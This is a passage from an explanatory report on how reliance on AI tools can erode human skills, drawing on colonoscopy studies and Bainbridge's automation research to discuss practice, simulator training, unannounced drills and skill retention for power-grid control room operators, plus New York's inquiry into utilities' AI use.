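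Pedersen and colleagues point out that the studies measured different things. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while still using AI on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though learning over a period that long could again mask a loss. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the medical evidence and concluded that it doesn't establish how large or lasting such harm is.

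If an AI tool crashes for an hour, control room operators are in the position of the Polish doctors, who expected to have the AI back soon. If a company withdraws the tool for months, the operators are more like the Norwegian doctors and may recover their old performance.

### Scheduled work without the AI

Bainbridge's first suggestion for keeping skills was to let operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift. After the Polish study, experts similarly called for regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder.

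However, the Polish doctors did 47% of the later examinations in the study without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the fall was real, unaided practice alone wasn't enough to prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. A grid operator could get that feedback by finding a remedy unaided and then comparing it with the AI's recommendation and a simulator run.

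Scheduled practice also seems to help operators' skill more than their awareness. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes an experiment in which 30 people controlled a simulated system, alternating between manual work and one of five levels of automation. The share of time spent on automation affected their awareness and performance much less than the level of automation did. A simulation like this can't show whether manual periods preserve skills over several years.

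The cost of having crews practise without the AI depends on what the AI does. Suppose a tool saves a grid operator $2,000 an hour, and each of five crews works without it for four hours a month. The operator would lose $480,000 in savings over 240 hours of practice a year. Practising on quiet nights would cost less, but the crews would then face only easy problems.

Asking operators to propose a remedy before they see the AI's recommendation takes only a few minutes each time and keeps the AI available as a check. But it may be weaker practice, because an operator who knows that the AI will answer in three minutes may not search very hard. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

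### Simulators, misleading advice and surprise drills

A simulator lets operators practise on hard problems without endangering anyone, and it needn't always be expensive. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and only fast, accurate reactions required a highly realistic one. Grid operators could probably learn a lot by replaying difficult days in the simulator they already use. If 40 operators each spend three shifts a year on this, it takes 120 shifts, about two-thirds of one operator's working year.

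Some training sessions should include misleading advice. The simulated AI might give advice based on an outdated network model, then crash once the operator has found the error, so that the operator practises both diagnosis and takeover. Telling people about AI's weaknesses is a poor substitute. In one trial in Sánchez's review, doctors with training in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. Whether practice with wrong advice works better than such training in control rooms is largely untested.

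The advice also has to be right most of the time, or operators will learn to reject all of it. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate for this reason. The same warning applies to errors that managers plant in live work. The risk is probably smaller in a simulator, where operators know that someone chose the errors.

No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies, such as how to solve an unfamiliar problem with the information available. A company that trains operators only to follow procedures has little reason to expect them to improvise when no procedure applies.

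Announced exercises do not reveal operators' loss of awareness, because an operator who knows that the AI will be switched off at 14:00 can spend the previous half-hour studying the grid, as the manual operators Bainbridge described did before a shift. An unannounced drill shows how long an operator takes to build up a picture of the grid from nothing. A supervisor could hide the AI's advice without warning and ask the operator which three lines are closest to their limits and what they would do if one of them failed.

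Running such a drill on the live grid carries some risk because the operator might miss a real problem. The supervisor could keep the AI running on another screen, choose an hour with plenty of spare capacity, and end the drill if anything unusual happens. For harder drills, the company could copy the current state of the grid into a simulator and have the operator take over there while a colleague runs the real grid. This requires an extra operator, but it tests whether the operator being drilled knew what was happening on the grid just before taking over.

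### Tasks kept manual on purpose

Operators may find it easier to stay aware if they always do part of the work. Endsley and Kiris's results suggest this, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. In a grid control room, the AI might forecast overloads and calculate the effects of switching, while operators choose the remedies for one region themselves. Crews could change regions every month.

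If operators work manually for part of every shift, the company gives up some of the AI's benefit, and possibly some safety if the AI chooses better remedies than they do. Manual work is also a poor choice when operators are overloaded. Bainbridge cites research in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. Letting the AI take on more during busy hours would make sense, although operators must always be able to see which tasks it has.

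The manual work should also require thought. An operator can retype the AI's switching plan into another program without understanding the plan. Predicting the next hour's highest line loading before looking at the forecast takes a minute and requires some knowledge of the grid.

Operators may want to work manually for their own reasons. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch it to manual. She described monitoring as very boring but very responsible work, with no chance to develop the skills that the responsibility requires.

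### New York's inquiry into utilities' AI

In an order dated 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, opened an inquiry into how they use AI. The headline of Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls this an audit, but the "growing dependency" is a concern behind the inquiry, not a finding.

Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's electricity, gas and water utilities had 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The commission will compare those policies with common frameworks for governing AI. Its concerns include cyberattacks, false outputs and "functional brittleness". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the utilities will have to report twice a year.

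The commission could better measure dependency by asking when staff last did each task without AI and how long it took them, as well as where AI is used. Two utilities might predict power cuts with the same tool, but one might have staff who make their own forecast every week while the other has nobody left who knows how. A list of uses alone would not show that difference. With two reports a year, the commission would soon see which tasks staff were no longer doing without AI.

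### Whether old skills are worth keeping

Practising manual control takes time that operators could spend learning something more useful. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a possible shift in doctors' core competence from memorising facts to checking and adapting AI output. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* discusses a related change, handing routine work such as documentation and scheduling to AI. A control room that applied this idea would train operators mainly to check recommendations.

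The objection holds for many skills. Few people would want grid operators to practise calculating power flows by hand, because a conventional simulator can do it without the AI. Checking an answer can also take less skill than finding one. For example, an operator who couldn't devise a switching plan may still be able to confirm in a simulator that it keeps every line within its limits.

Knowing how to check a plan doesn't help when the AI has stopped producing plans. A skill is worth keeping if the company's emergency plan relies on it and nothing else can do the job. Operators of a grid with an AI adviser should therefore still be able to find remedies in the simulator, which is the first fallback when the AI fails, and field crews should still be able to operate a switch by hand. Keeping a human skill makes less sense if an independent automatic controller would handle the emergency better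 than people could.

Companies should be more reluctant to drop a skill altogether than to pause practising it, because the people who could teach it eventually leave. Suppose a control room has 40 operators who learned to work without AI, and two of them retire each year. If their replacements learn only with the AI, half the room will never have worked without it after ten years. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning* calls this *never-skilling*. The Norwegian study offers little reassurance about this risk, since even its inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. Bainbridge raised the same concern in 1983, when automated plants were monitored by former manual operators whose successors would not have the same skills.

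Not every operator needs to keep every skill. If the 40 operators work in five crews of eight, training two people in each crew takes a quarter of the time needed to train everyone, and usually leaves at least one of them on shift. A company that stops maintaining a skill entirely should replace every step in its emergency plan that depends on that skill before the last person who has it retires.
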